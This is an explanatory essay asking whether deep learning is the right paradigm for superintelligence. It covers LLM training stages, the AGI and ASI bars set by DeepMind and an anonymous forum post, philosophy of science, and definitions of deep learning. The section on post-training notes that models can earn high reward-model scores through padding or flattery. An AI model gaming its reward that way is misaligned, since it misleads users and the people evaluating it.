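# Is deep learning the right paradigm for building superintelligence?

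## Deep learning, superintelligence and the question between them

Deep learning is the method behind most of the well-known AI systems of the past decade. Engineers set up a many-layered network of adjustable numbers and train it by repeatedly making small changes to those numbers to reduce a measured error or increase a measured reward. Superintelligence is a hypothetical system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Many of the largest AI organisations are working towards a more modest target, a system about as capable as a typical person, and are relying on deep learning to reach it. Researchers disagree about whether deep learning could also produce superintelligence. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, and a good deal of it comes from people using the same words for different things.

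### How a frontier model is made

Frontier models are the most capable AI systems of the day. Most are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train to predict text and then tune with feedback and reinforcement learning. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of scientists.

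A network stores what it has learned in its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report by the chip-maker NVIDIA, describes an open model of the same name with 550 billion parameters. The model uses only 55 billion of them to process any one piece of text because it is a "mixture of experts", in which a small routing network picks a few blocks out of many for each piece. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an older example, Mixtral, whose router picks two blocks out of eight. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters but does about as much computation as an ordinary model with 13 billion.

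Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through the layers. In most current models the layers follow a design called the transformer, whose central operation is attention: for each token, the network computes how relevant each earlier token is and mixes in information from it accordingly. In the sentence "Marta lent Ivo her bicycle because his had a flat tyre", attention lets the list for "his" take in information from "Ivo". After the last layer the network puts out a probability for every token that could come next. (Nemotron 3 Ultra combines attention with a different kind of layer named Mamba, so developers do vary this part of the recipe.)

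At the start the parameters are random and the probabilities are worthless. Pretraining improves them. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the network and scores each prediction by a loss, a number that is large when the network gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) states the aim as making each token as likely as possible given the tokens before it. Written as an error to minimise, and averaged over a text of $T$ tokens, the aim becomes

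$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together and $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before $x_t$. If the network gave the right token a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. If it gave one chance in a hundred, the token adds 4.6.

Gradient descent brings the loss down. An algorithm called backpropagation works out, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Each parameter then moves a small step in the direction that lowers it,

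$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

with $\eta$ setting the size of the step, and the procedure starts again on the next batch of text. NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens. Nobody writes grammar or chemistry into the network by hand. It picks them up to the extent that they help with the next token.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published this loss for a series of the company's models. *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, in the Free Press Journal, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI says transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8. The differences between these values look tiny. (With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 means the network is about as unsure as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens.) It was not obvious beforehand which ability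 would appear at which loss, and OpenAI does not claim to know which abilities will come next.

Pretraining produces a base model, which makes a poor assistant. Given a quiz question, it may continue with another quiz question, because quiz questions often appear together in print. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, starts from this behaviour. Developers first correct it by training the model to imitate demonstrations, which pair instructions with good responses. They then use preference tuning, in which people choose between two of the model's answers. A second network is often trained to predict these choices, and its score becomes the reward. This scoring is the weak point, because padding or flattery can earn a high score.

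Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does without a learned judge. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming job, and a program checks whether the answer matches or the tests pass. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives one objective for both kinds of reinforcement learning, the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q,\;o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\,[\,r(o)\,]$$

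Here $q$ is a question, $o$ is the model $\pi_\theta$'s output, and $r(o)$ is the reward. Only the source of $r$ differs. Training makes high-reward outputs more probable and other outputs less probable. This stage matters a great deal for superintelligence because the model is no longer copying people, and reasoning that no person ever wrote down earns the full reward if it ends in the right answer.

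Microsoft AI (2026), in its report on the model MAI-Thinking-1, says it designed this stage for "log-linear" improvement over many thousands of steps, which means that each further gain of the same size takes a multiple of the training that came before. Consistent with this, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that over the past year the stages after pretraining have begun to match and overtake pretraining as the most compute-intensive part of the pipeline.

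The model also uses computation when it answers. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, sometimes at great length, before giving a final answer. It may also make several attempts and keep one, look things up, or run code. The parameters are fixed once training ends, so nothing a user tells the model changes the network. If a user corrects a mistake, the model can repeat it in a new conversation unless the developer retrains the model or other software saves the correction and includes it as text in the model's input.

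People disagree about which stage contributes most to a model's ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post that released OpenAI's figures, argues that the other techniques mostly harness an intelligence that pretraining creates. But he concedes, as Mint's *Explained* reports, that step-by-step reasoning raises ability drastically without lowering the pretraining loss at all. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and credits the progress of those years almost entirely to later training and reasoning. The loss has since begun to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, finds that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to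 early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

The dispute matters less to the question of deep learning as a whole, because pretraining and reinforcement learning both adjust the parameters of one network by gradient steps. But an argument against text prediction alone, even a good one, does not address much of the present method.

TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 among the strongest systems of late 2026. Genewein and colleagues report that this generation of AI has produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They still find clear limits in learning after training, very long tasks and robust planning. Performance is also uneven. *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's summary of the scientists' review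 in February, mentions failures at counting objects.

### How high the bar stands

Companies usually name artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as their target. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recounts that Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, proposed the term in 2001 without knowing that another writer, Gubrud, had already used it. The term has never had one meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects definitions based on economically valuable work, autonomy, or effects across the whole economy. Another definition produces a percentage score, with GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Whether that is true depends on the definition used.

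Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, use AGI to mean a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be far better than people at many things from the start, because current models already are, though they lack generality.

The idea of artificial superintelligence (ASI) goes back at least to 1965, when I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses people in all intellectual activities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom returned to the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) paraphrases his definition as an intellect significantly superior to humanity in all relevant domains. Neither definition helps much in deciding whether a particular system qualifies.

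Genewein and colleagues try to give a firmer definition. They define an ASI as a system that, on virtually all tasks, reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and that takes perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts' work amounts to hundreds of thousands of person-years, or about the output of a whole specialised research field. The definition limits them to 2010 technology because people with unlimited tools could match any superintelligence by first building one and then giving it the problem. Ten years with 2010 technology is too little for that. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but doesn't qualify because it is too narrow. Millions of copies of one model working together can count as a single ASI.

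The report also considers a stricter test, under which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it no longer improves the results. The report sets this test aside, partly because people might keep improving with AI's help, which would keep raising the bar for a long time.

*For the Record* (2023), an anonymous internet forum post written about six weeks after ChatGPT's release, sets a much higher bar. Its full title ends in "DL ∩ ASI = ∅", set notation for the claim that no deep learning system will ever be a superintelligence. The poster avoids the term AGI because people disagree about its meaning, and instead wants achievements overwhelming enough to end all debate immediately. Passing for human in conversation and driving a car unaided do not count. The examples that do are a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures the output of a star), colony ships that travel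 between galaxies at nine tenths of the speed of light, and tiny robots that consume the whole biosphere.

These feats require much besides intelligence. Accelerating each kilogram of a ship to nine tenths of the speed of light takes about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ joules, the energy of a 28-megaton explosion. Genewein and colleagues insist that ASI would not be omnipotent: moving matter takes time and energy, biological processes limit the speed of experiments on living things, and Dyson spheres are not assured. Suppose deep learning yields a system that does a research field's decade of work in one year, on nearly any problem given to it, but intergalactic ships prove impossible for anyone to build. Deep learning would then have succeeded by DeepMind's bar and failed by the post's.

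Conversely, a program that designed biosphere-eating robots and could do nothing else would have contributed one of the post's listed feats but failed DeepMind's breadth requirement.

Nobody would argue about whether a system had cleared the higher bar, which is the merit its author wanted. But a technology could take over most of the world's intellectual work and still count as a failure. One reply to *For the Record* made the related complaint that the point of no return, which probably lies well below superintelligence, matters more for decisions.

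### The question, and why AGI does not settle it

Whether deep learning is the right paradigm for building superintelligence depends on two questions. The first is whether it could produce a system that clears DeepMind's bar, using compute, data, money, labour and time that people could plausibly assemble. The second is what would make a research paradigm (the shared concepts, standards of success and practical know-how of a research community) "right" for that purpose. It might be right because it can reach the goal at all, because it gets there sooner or more cheaply than its rivals, or because it helps to build whatever does get there. *For the Record* predicts first that deep learning will not be sufficient for superintelligence, and then that it will play no part in it. DeepMind's bar suits our two questions better than the one in *For the Record* because it measures what a system can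 work out, regardless of how much industry supports that system.

Showing that deep learning can produce AGI would not show that it can produce superintelligence. A model could plausibly reach the median human level by learning what people have already worked out and written down, but outperforming an entire research field may require concepts that are not in the training data. Genewein and colleagues call this possibility an "abstraction barrier". They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today, but with its scientific content limited to what people knew before Newton, and think it highly improbable that the model would derive general relativity. Training also requires some way to score the model's work, which gets harder once the work goes beyond what experts can judge.

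There is also a case that the step from AGI to ASI would be the easy one. Software can be copied perfectly, and extra hardware can make it run faster. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's systems, would fall short of superintelligence, even if none of them individually exceeded human level. On this view, most of the difficulty is in building the first AGI, and the remaining problems are computing supply and organisation. This assumes that large groups of near-identical copies would work well together, which the same report treats as an open question.

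A reply under *For the Record* suggests that AGI is probably so much easier to build than ASI that humans will only ever build AGI, and AGIs will then build ASI using whatever methods they prefer. In that case, deep learning could lead to superintelligence by producing AGI, even if it never produced superintelligence directly.

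## What a research paradigm consists of

Calling deep learning a paradigm implies that the people who work on it share concepts, standards and practical know-how as well as an algorithm. They can disagree about one of these and agree on the others. For example, two researchers may agree on what a system did but disagree about whether it was progress, because they hold it to different standards.

### Where the idea comes from

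The word "paradigm" owes its popularity to a historian of science. Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, argued that scientists in a mature field spend most of their time on "normal science", which means solving puzzles inside a framework that they take for granted. Every so often a revolution replaces the framework. Kuhn did not keep the word to one meaning. Masterman (1970), in *The Nature of a Paradigm*, found at least 21 senses of it in his book, including a textbook, an analogy, a way of seeing and an anomalous pack of cards. (Kuhn, replying to her, gave the number as 22.)

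Masterman worked in computing and admired the book. She sorted the senses into three groups: a world view, a set of habits built around an accepted achievement, and a concrete tool for solving puzzles. She thought the tool was fundamental. She argued that a new science starts with a trick that works and the insight that it applies to the field, and that the formal theory nearly always comes much later.

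In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn conceded that his wording had caused needless trouble. He proposed the name "disciplinary matrix" for everything the members of a scientific community share, and described its four main components.

Symbolic generalisations are formulas that members of a research community use without argument, such as $f = ma$. They often work partly as laws and partly as definitions. Kuhn says Ohm's law met fierce opposition because accepting it required changing the meanings of "current" and "resistance".

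Models range from useful pictures (gas molecules behave like tiny billiard balls) to firm beliefs about what exists. They influence what a community accepts as an explanation and which unsolved puzzles it thinks are important. Members of the community don't have to agree on them. For example, chemists in the early nineteenth century used the laws of chemical proportion that came out of Dalton's atomic theory while arguing over whether atoms existed.

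Values are the community's criteria for good work. Predictions should be accurate and preferably quantitative, and theories should be simple and consistent. Scientists who share these values can apply them differently. Einstein found the inconsistency in early quantum theory intolerable, while Bohr expected ordinary research to clear it up. Kuhn thought this variation was useful because research would stop if every scientist treated every anomaly as a crisis, and there would be few or no revolutions if nobody ever did.

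Exemplars are solved problems from which newcomers learn. Physics students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but could not do the exercises at the end. They can solve a new problem once they see how it resembles one they have already solved. Kuhn's historical example begins with Galileo's work on balls rolling down slopes. Huygens later solved the problem of a solid pendulum by imagining it as many of Galileo's simple pendulums joined together, and Daniel Bernoulli then found the speed of water leaving a tank by treating the water like Huygens's pendulum.

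Kuhn called what people learn this way "tacit knowledge", a term he borrowed from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose central observation was that we know more than we can tell. For example, a cyclist can stay upright without being able to explain how. Kuhn denied that this makes science a matter of private hunches, because a community tests its tacit knowledge and passes it on through training. He was experimenting with a computer program to study this knowledge, but he doubted that anyone could replace it with a full list of rules for when two situations count as similar.

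The three-part definition condenses Kuhn's list. Concepts cover his generalisations and models, standards cover his values, and know-how covers what people learn from exemplars. The definition uses "paradigm" in the broad sense, which Kuhn came to regret. Kindi's *Kuhn's Paradigms* quotes him complaining that he had stretched the word from concrete models to "the whole bloody tradition". The broad sense is the useful one here because the dispute about superintelligence concerns the whole tradition rather than a single textbook success.

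The scientific communities Kuhn described typically have about a hundred specialists, and he thought a revolution might involve fewer than twenty-five people. One paradigm can therefore contain others. For example, a new network architecture might overturn how one group of specialists works while leaving deep learning as a whole in place.

### Deep learning's concepts, standards and know-how

The loss formula plays a role in deep learning rather like that of $f = ma$ in mechanics. It is partly a definition, because it specifies that a network has learned something when its error goes down. A critic who says that a network merely predicts words and has learned nothing about grammar can accept the measured error, but is rejecting this definition of learning, much as Ohm's opponents rejected his definitions.

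Generalisation is how well a network does on examples that it did not train on. A large enough network can memorise its training data, so a low training loss alone is weak evidence that it generalises. Nguyen points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that bigger neural networks tend to generalise better, whereas classical statistics predicts that bigger models should eventually generalise worse. Researchers also picture the loss as a landscape and training as a walk downhill. This picture suggests that training should get stuck in the first small valley it reaches, but large networks mostly avoid this. Engineers relied on both surprising results for years before theorists could partly explain them, which is the order of events that Masterman described.

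Scaling is the idea that performance improves predictably with size, data and computation. A simple scaling law has the form

$$L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-b}$$

where $C$ is the computation spent on training, $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of computation removes, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that researchers fit to smaller runs. Suppose $b$ is 0.05. Halving the removable part of the loss then takes $2^{20}$ times the computation, or about a million times. Such laws have held across many orders of magnitude, Nguyen reports, and they let a laboratory estimate the final loss of an expensive run before paying for it.

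The most important standard is the held-out test, in which researchers score a model on examples they kept out of its training. A benchmark is a public, standardised version of such a test. Researchers also run ablations, in which they remove one component of a system, retrain it and measure how far the score falls. An ablation can show that a component helps without showing why.

These standards have well-known weaknesses. Test questions leak into training data. Image classifiers have learned to recognise cows by the grass behind them, and did much worse with cows on a beach. Adding or removing a few tasks can change how a benchmark ranks methods. Researchers usually respond by building a better benchmark, which shows how committed they are to measured performance. Nguyen suggests that AI systems may still be poor at learning continually over long periods partly because the field lacks a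 strong benchmark for it. If so, the paradigm's standards affect which of its defects researchers fix.

The know-how is harder to describe, as Polanyi would have expected, but some of it is simple enough to illustrate. A network's weights start as random numbers, and their spread affects whether signals grow or shrink as they pass through the layers. If signals grow by 10% at each layer, they are almost 14,000 times larger after a hundred layers. If they shrink by 10%, less than one part in 37,000 survives. Engineers therefore pick a spread that keeps signals about the same size, with a variance of roughly $1/n$ for a unit with $n$ inputs. They also vary the size of the training steps. The steps typically start very small, because large early steps can ruin a training run, then increase for a while before declining.

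Other choices have no neat formula. Someone has to remove duplicates and junk from the training text without throwing away the rare material that makes the model versatile. In a large run, the loss sometimes jumps without warning. Engineers may then go back to a saved copy of the network and skip the data that came just before the jump, or they may continue with smaller steps. Experience helps a great deal in choosing between these options.

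Nguyen describes this part of the work as a mix of extensive search, manual tuning and expert intuition, and notes that this has led many people to call the field "alchemy". The criticism is partly fair. Medicine also works without complete theories, but Nguyen argues that deep learning has the further problem that researchers often can't tell whether to look for an explanation in single neurons, in the training data or in the optimisation. Some of this know-how has become theory, though. Engineers once had to find by trial and error how the best step size changes as a model grows, but they can now predict it using mathematical work on extremely wide networks.

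All this know-how gives deep learning an advantage over any new method, whether or not deep learning's basic idea is better. The first version of a rival method may lose a comparison only because nobody has yet learned how to run it well.

### How symbolic AI would judge the same system

Symbolic AI is the older, once dominant approach in which programmers represent knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. Its central concepts are representation, inference and search. By its standards, a good system reaches its answers through steps that a person can follow and check. Its exemplars include programs that prove theorems from axioms and programs that plan how to stack toy blocks. Its know-how consists of choosing a good representation, getting rules from human experts and narrowing the search so that it finishes in a practical amount of time.

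Nguyen mentions that language models able to solve research-level mathematics problems have also answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, an error users reported in 2024. Suppose such a model gets 98% of decimal comparisons right on a held-out test. A deep learning researcher would try to reduce the 2% error rate by checking which examples cause it and adding training data. A symbolic researcher would take the errors as proof that the model lacks the rule for comparing decimals, since anything that reliably applied the rule would get every case right, and would conclude that raising the score to 99% would not fix this.

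A ten-line program that compares decimals perfectly will give the wrong answer if asked whether software version 9.9 or 9.11 is newer. It will pick 9.9, because version numbers don't work like decimals. The symbolic researcher would add another rule, but the deep learning researcher would object that the program will need a new rule for every new situation. Nguyen's history supports both complaints, since symbolic systems were easy to trace but performed poorly outside carefully restricted settings.

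Kuhn compared people in this position to members of different language communities, who have to translate each other. Karl Popper objected, in a chapter of *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970), that this exaggerates a difficulty into an impossibility. The decimal example supports Popper, because each researcher can state the other's complaint perfectly well, though they disagree about how much each complaint matters. DeepMind's criterion for superintelligence is performance, which suits deep learning's standards, but the performance has to be reliable, which also gives the symbolic researcher's complaint some weight.

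### When to abandon an approach

Kuhn's shared values don't determine when scientists should give up on a paradigm. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who had learned much from Popper, wanted a firmer standard. In his chapter of the same volume, he describes science as a competition between research programmes. Each has a "hard core" of claims that its members have decided not to give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they are free to change when a prediction fails.

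Lakatos saw nothing dishonest in this, provided that the changes to the belt predict new facts and at least some of the predictions come true. He called a programme that meets this condition progressive. In a degenerating programme, the changes only accommodate what people already know. For example, the followers of Descartes, who believed that bodies move only when something pushes them, restated Newton's gravity in their own terms but learned nothing new by doing so.

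Deep learning fits Lakatos's scheme fairly well. Its hard core is roughly the claim that a large network can learn what a task requires through many small adjustments that reduce error or raise reward. When a model fails, researchers change the data, the architecture or the reward and keep the claim. Scaling laws are the best evidence that the programme is progressive, since researchers have used them to correctly predict the loss of models not yet trained. But the laws don't predict which abilities a model with a given loss will have, and Nguyen observes that successes in the field usually come from exploration and seldom confirm a prediction. Deep learning therefore does worse on Lakatos's test than its products would suggest, unless a new ability counts as a new fact even when nobody predicted it.

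Failure alone is never enough, for Lakatos, to eliminate a programme. His example is William Prout, who claimed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements were whole numbers. Measurements kept contradicting him, and in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas declared the idea baseless. Decades later Ernest Rutherford's school found that chemically identical atoms can differ in weight, so that many supposedly pure elements were mixtures, and Prout's idea became a foundation of atomic theory. Stas had measured correctly and drawn the wrong conclusion. (Lakatos admits to tidying up this history. And a story about an idea that recovered says little about how often ideas do.)

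For Lakatos, dropping a programme is justified when a rival explains its past successes and then goes further. By this standard, deep learning's defects, however many, would not be a reason to abandon it until something else could match what it already does. Lakatos also wanted people to shelter a young programme from an established competitor for a while, which protects the alternatives to deep learning too. But he gave no time limit, and he accepted that an experiment's decisive importance may become clear only decades later, so his account is little help to a laboratory deciding what to fund this year.

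In 1977, Larry Laudan offered a more practical way to decide. He judged "research traditions" by the number and importance of the problems they solve, weighed against the anomalies and conceptual difficulties they leave. Deep learning's lack of good explanations would count against it, even if its predictions succeeded. Laudan also distinguished accepting a tradition from pursuing it. It makes sense to rely on the tradition that has solved the most, while some people work on another that has solved less but is improving faster. A company could sensibly build its products with deep learning and still pay a small team to try something else.

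The problems are hard to weigh against each other. Someone selling office software may care most about the thousands of routine tasks that a model handles well, while someone trying to build superintelligence may care more about a single unsolved problem if original science turns out to depend on it. Laudan's method is useful for identifying this disagreement, but it doesn't determine how much weight each problem should get.

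### Whether engineering has paradigms

All of these thinkers were writing mainly about science, but AI is largely engineering. AI researchers build the systems they study, whereas physicists study things that would exist without physics. A scientific theory is meant to be true, while a program only has to work. Kuhn described scientific communities as almost the only judges of their own work, but customers also judge the work of AI companies, since they can often see whether a program works.

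The objection is right about how paradigms compete. A translation program that works well is good by almost anyone's standards, so an overwhelming practical success can end an argument between schools without changing anyone's world view. Engineers can also combine two approaches. Many language models now call calculators and other conventional software, which Nguyen treats as partly restoring the predictability of symbolic AI.

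Engineers can still have paradigms. They share concepts, standards and know-how, and newcomers learn from worked examples, just as physics students do. Masterman held that basic, applied and technological research all consist mostly of habitual puzzle-solving, and she criticised Kuhn for leaving too little room for technology. Deep learning may depend on its standards even more than physics does. Nguyen argues that AI researchers often have to rely on testing in place of understanding, so those who choose a poor test have little theory to help them notice the mistake.

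Relying on customers to judge results also works less well as systems become more capable. A customer who reads both languages can tell whether a translation is accurate, but would have no similar way to check new biology that even specialists struggled to judge.

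## Which systems count as deep learning

A prediction that deep learning will fall short of superintelligence could be about today's chatbots, or about every machine that learns with artificial neurons. People who make such predictions often don't say which they mean, so two of them can appear to disagree completely while expecting much the same future.

### Four readings, from narrow to broad

On the narrowest reading, deep learning means LLMs as companies build them now, only larger. A somewhat broader reading covers all transformers, including those that process images, video or robot movements. A still broader reading covers any deep network trained in small steps, whatever its architecture. This includes the convolutional networks that came before transformers in image recognition, and probably whatever replaces transformers. The broadest reading covers any network of simple units that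 learns by changing its connections, with or without layers and gradients, which arguably includes the human brain.

Each reading of "deep learning" includes the narrower ones, with a few awkward exceptions. For example, Nemotron 3 Ultra is an LLM but not a pure transformer, because it has Mamba layers. If no deep network could be superintelligent, then no LLM could be either, but some other deep network could succeed even if every LLM fell short. A superintelligent LLM would also count as a success under every broader reading.

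The failings of chatbots are therefore weak evidence against deep networks in general, and the fact that the brain is a neural network is equally weak evidence in favor of LLMs.

### A rule of thumb, and a reply that includes everything

*For the Record* offers a rule of thumb that a new architecture counts as deep learning if it has at least millions of parameters that start at random values, form largely uniform layers, and are updated by a simple algorithm such as backpropagation. The post's prediction is meant to cover architectures that nobody has invented yet, so it comes close to the deep-network reading.

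The rule excludes LeNet-5, a 1998 network that read handwritten digits, because it had only about 60,000 parameters, though hardly anyone would deny that it was deep learning. This hardly matters for superintelligence, because any plausible candidate will be far larger. The requirement for random starting values could matter more. If engineers copied the wiring of an animal's brain into a large network and then trained it by gradient descent, the network would fail the rule even though the training was ordinary.

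The rule also leaves open how much else a system may contain. One commenter said their confidence in the prediction depended heavily on this, and on whether the system had to be a single network. The post addresses this only for its stronger claim, that the first superintelligence will not use deep learning at all. A few convolutional layers that process the system's visual input would be enough to refute that claim, but chips that deep learning helped to design would not. The post gives no such guidance for its weaker claim, that deep learning will not be sufficient.

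Another commenter argued that every intelligent system is a special case of deep learning. In this view, any system that has to draw inferences from evidence will end up adjusting a large network of interacting parts by a method that looks like gradient descent, though not necessarily backpropagation. This core will remain no matter how much other structure a designer adds.

The commenter denied that the claim was vacuous, and it does have some content as a theory of intelligence, since an intelligent program made entirely of hand-written rules would seem to refute it. But it can't help anyone choose a research paradigm. If every successful rival counts as deep learning because it is intelligent, then "deep learning will reach superintelligence" means only that some system will.

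### Evolutions and shifts

Genewein and colleagues instead define the current paradigm by current practice, as a transformer that is pretrained, tuned and then frozen, and that uses written reasoning, retrieved documents and tools. They report a "relatively broad consensus" that this paradigm is not enough even for AGI.

They then divide possible changes into evolutions and shifts. An evolution adds something a large research community is already working on with frontier-scale models, such as a much longer memory or continual learning (lasting learning after the main training ends). A shift is more drastic and harder to predict, such as a completely new architecture or optimisation method. They suggest shifts might involve analog computing, pretraining by reinforcement learning, or spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses as brain cells do.

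The distinction between shifts and evolutions is useful for forecasting because outsiders can watch progress on an evolution. But it depends partly on how many people are working on an idea, so a shift could become an evolution once enough laboratories take it up. The report discusses Mamba among the evolutions even though it is a new architecture. It also splits world models, which let a system predict the results of its actions, treating explicit ones as a possible shift and better internal ones as part of the evolution.

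A shift in this sense need not leave deep learning. A many-layered network trained by reinforcement learning from the start would break with current practice but still be a deep network. Genewein and colleagues separately list, as a potential bottleneck, the more radical possibility that AGI is out of reach for large pretrained networks with all their additions, or for stochastic gradient descent itself.

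Other lists of future paradigms have the same overlap. The Computing Community Consortium (2025), an American body that promotes computing research, reports suggestions that include quantum AI, neuro-symbolic AI, neuromorphic (brain-like) computing and embodied AI. Embodied AI is based on the view that intelligence needs a body in a real environment. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), in a report on the future of the field, presents it as a third paradigm beside explicit knowledge and neural networks. The same report describes robots that learn by reinforcement over very large numbers of trials. If such a robot's controller is a deep network, the robot belongs to both the embodied AI and neural network paradigms.

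### How far back the paths divide

Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, responds to people who say that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He asks how new that paradigm would have to be. He treats the history of LLMs as an evolutionary tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots tuned on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. All of today's chatbots share a recent common ancestor, and he asks which ancestor they will share with the first AGI.

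If the paths divide after 2017, AGI will be a new kind of transformer. If they divide between 2010 and 2017, it will be another kind of deep network. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning.

He also converts these distances into waiting times with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted $t$ years can expect to last about $t$ more. In a common form of the law, the probability that the next comparable advance has still not arrived after another $s$ years is

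$$P(\text{still waiting}) = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

which falls to one half when $s = t$ and to three quarters when $s = t/3$. Transformers were nine years old when he wrote, so the median wait for an equally large advance is nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, he gives sixteen years and five.

These figures depend on the dates he chose. Dating modern deep learning from 1986, when backpropagation became widely known, would give a median of forty years and a 25% chance within about thirteen. Each estimate also rests on a single interval. In a separate argument, Alexander expects progress to be faster than the law implies because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly.

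Another weakness of the tree is that some systems belong on two branches. A system that combines a language model with a proof checker descends from both deep learning and the symbolic theorem provers of the 1950s, so classifying it by its latest common ancestor with a chatbot would leave out the theorem provers.

### Six test cases

The table applies the four readings to proposed and existing systems. A joint-embedding world model learns to predict an abstract summary of the missing part of a scene, without details such as individual pixels. A proof checker is a conventional program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. The last column shows how each system fits the distinction between evolution and shift.

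| System | LLMs as they are | Transformers | Deep networks | Learning networks of simple units | Place in the scheme of Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM with memory and tools | Yes, if the memory is saved text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Current practice; better memory is an evolution |
| AlphaZero | No | No | Its network, but not its search | Its network, but not its search | Not classified |
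| Joint-embedding world model | No | Often | Yes | Yes | Could be either |
| LLM with a proof checker | The LLM only | The LLM only | The LLM only | The LLM only | Current practice, as tool use |
| Society of LLM agents | Each member | Each member | Each member | Each member | A separate route to superintelligence |
| Spiking network on new hardware | No | Rarely | Only if it has many layers and learns in small steps that reduce error or raise reward | Yes | Shift |

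Broadening the definition of a neural network doesn't settle whether hybrid systems count as deep learning, because no definition would cover a proof checker, which doesn't learn. It is more useful to ask what each part of a hybrid contributes.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, has a network that picks out promising moves and estimates who is winning. A conventional search uses this guidance to look ahead, and would be far too slow without it. The results of the search then become training data for the network, which would otherwise have no good moves to learn from. It seems fair to call AlphaZero a success for deep learning, though it also depended on search.

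The division of labour is clearer when an LLM is paired with a proof checker, because the LLM has to find the proof and the checker only accepts or rejects it. A deep learning researcher would call the checker a tool, but it provides the reliability that symbolic researchers ask for.

A society of agents raises the question of whether "deep learning" has to mean one network. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper, call systems of cooperating agents a paradigm of their own and contrast it with scaling a single model. In their analysis, a task has $D$ dimensions in all but splits into $K$ simpler tasks with at most $d$ dimensions each. Given $N$ training examples, the errors are roughly

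$$E_{\text{single}} \propto N^{-1/D} \qquad\qquad E_{\text{specialists}} \propto K\,N^{-1/d}$$

If $D$ is 100 and $d$ is 10, halving the error takes $2^{100}$ times as much data for the single network and $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, times as much for the specialists.

The result assumes that something sends each problem to the right specialist almost without error, and that the single network gets no benefit from the way the task divides. The second assumption is doubtful, since mixture-of-experts models already exploit such divisions. The specialists could also all be deep networks, so even if the argument is right, it is about how to organise deep networks and doesn't count against deep learning.

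The deep-network reading best suits the question about superintelligence. It covers enough systems that we would learn something important if they failed, while still allowing that a different paradigm could turn out to be better. Under this reading, a system can include a conventional program as long as the network does the work that nobody knows how to program by hand.

### Who rejects what

Sorting positions by which systems they count as deep learning resolves only some of the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines.

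Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who now works at the company AMI Labs, holds that current LLMs are not intelligent, because intelligence means solving new problems without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. He is rejecting only the narrowest reading of deep learning, not the whole field, and Alexander places him among those who think the first AGIs may well come from deep learning. LeCun objects mainly to what LLMs learn to predict. The joint-embedding models he championed at Meta are also deep networks, and several of them are transformers.

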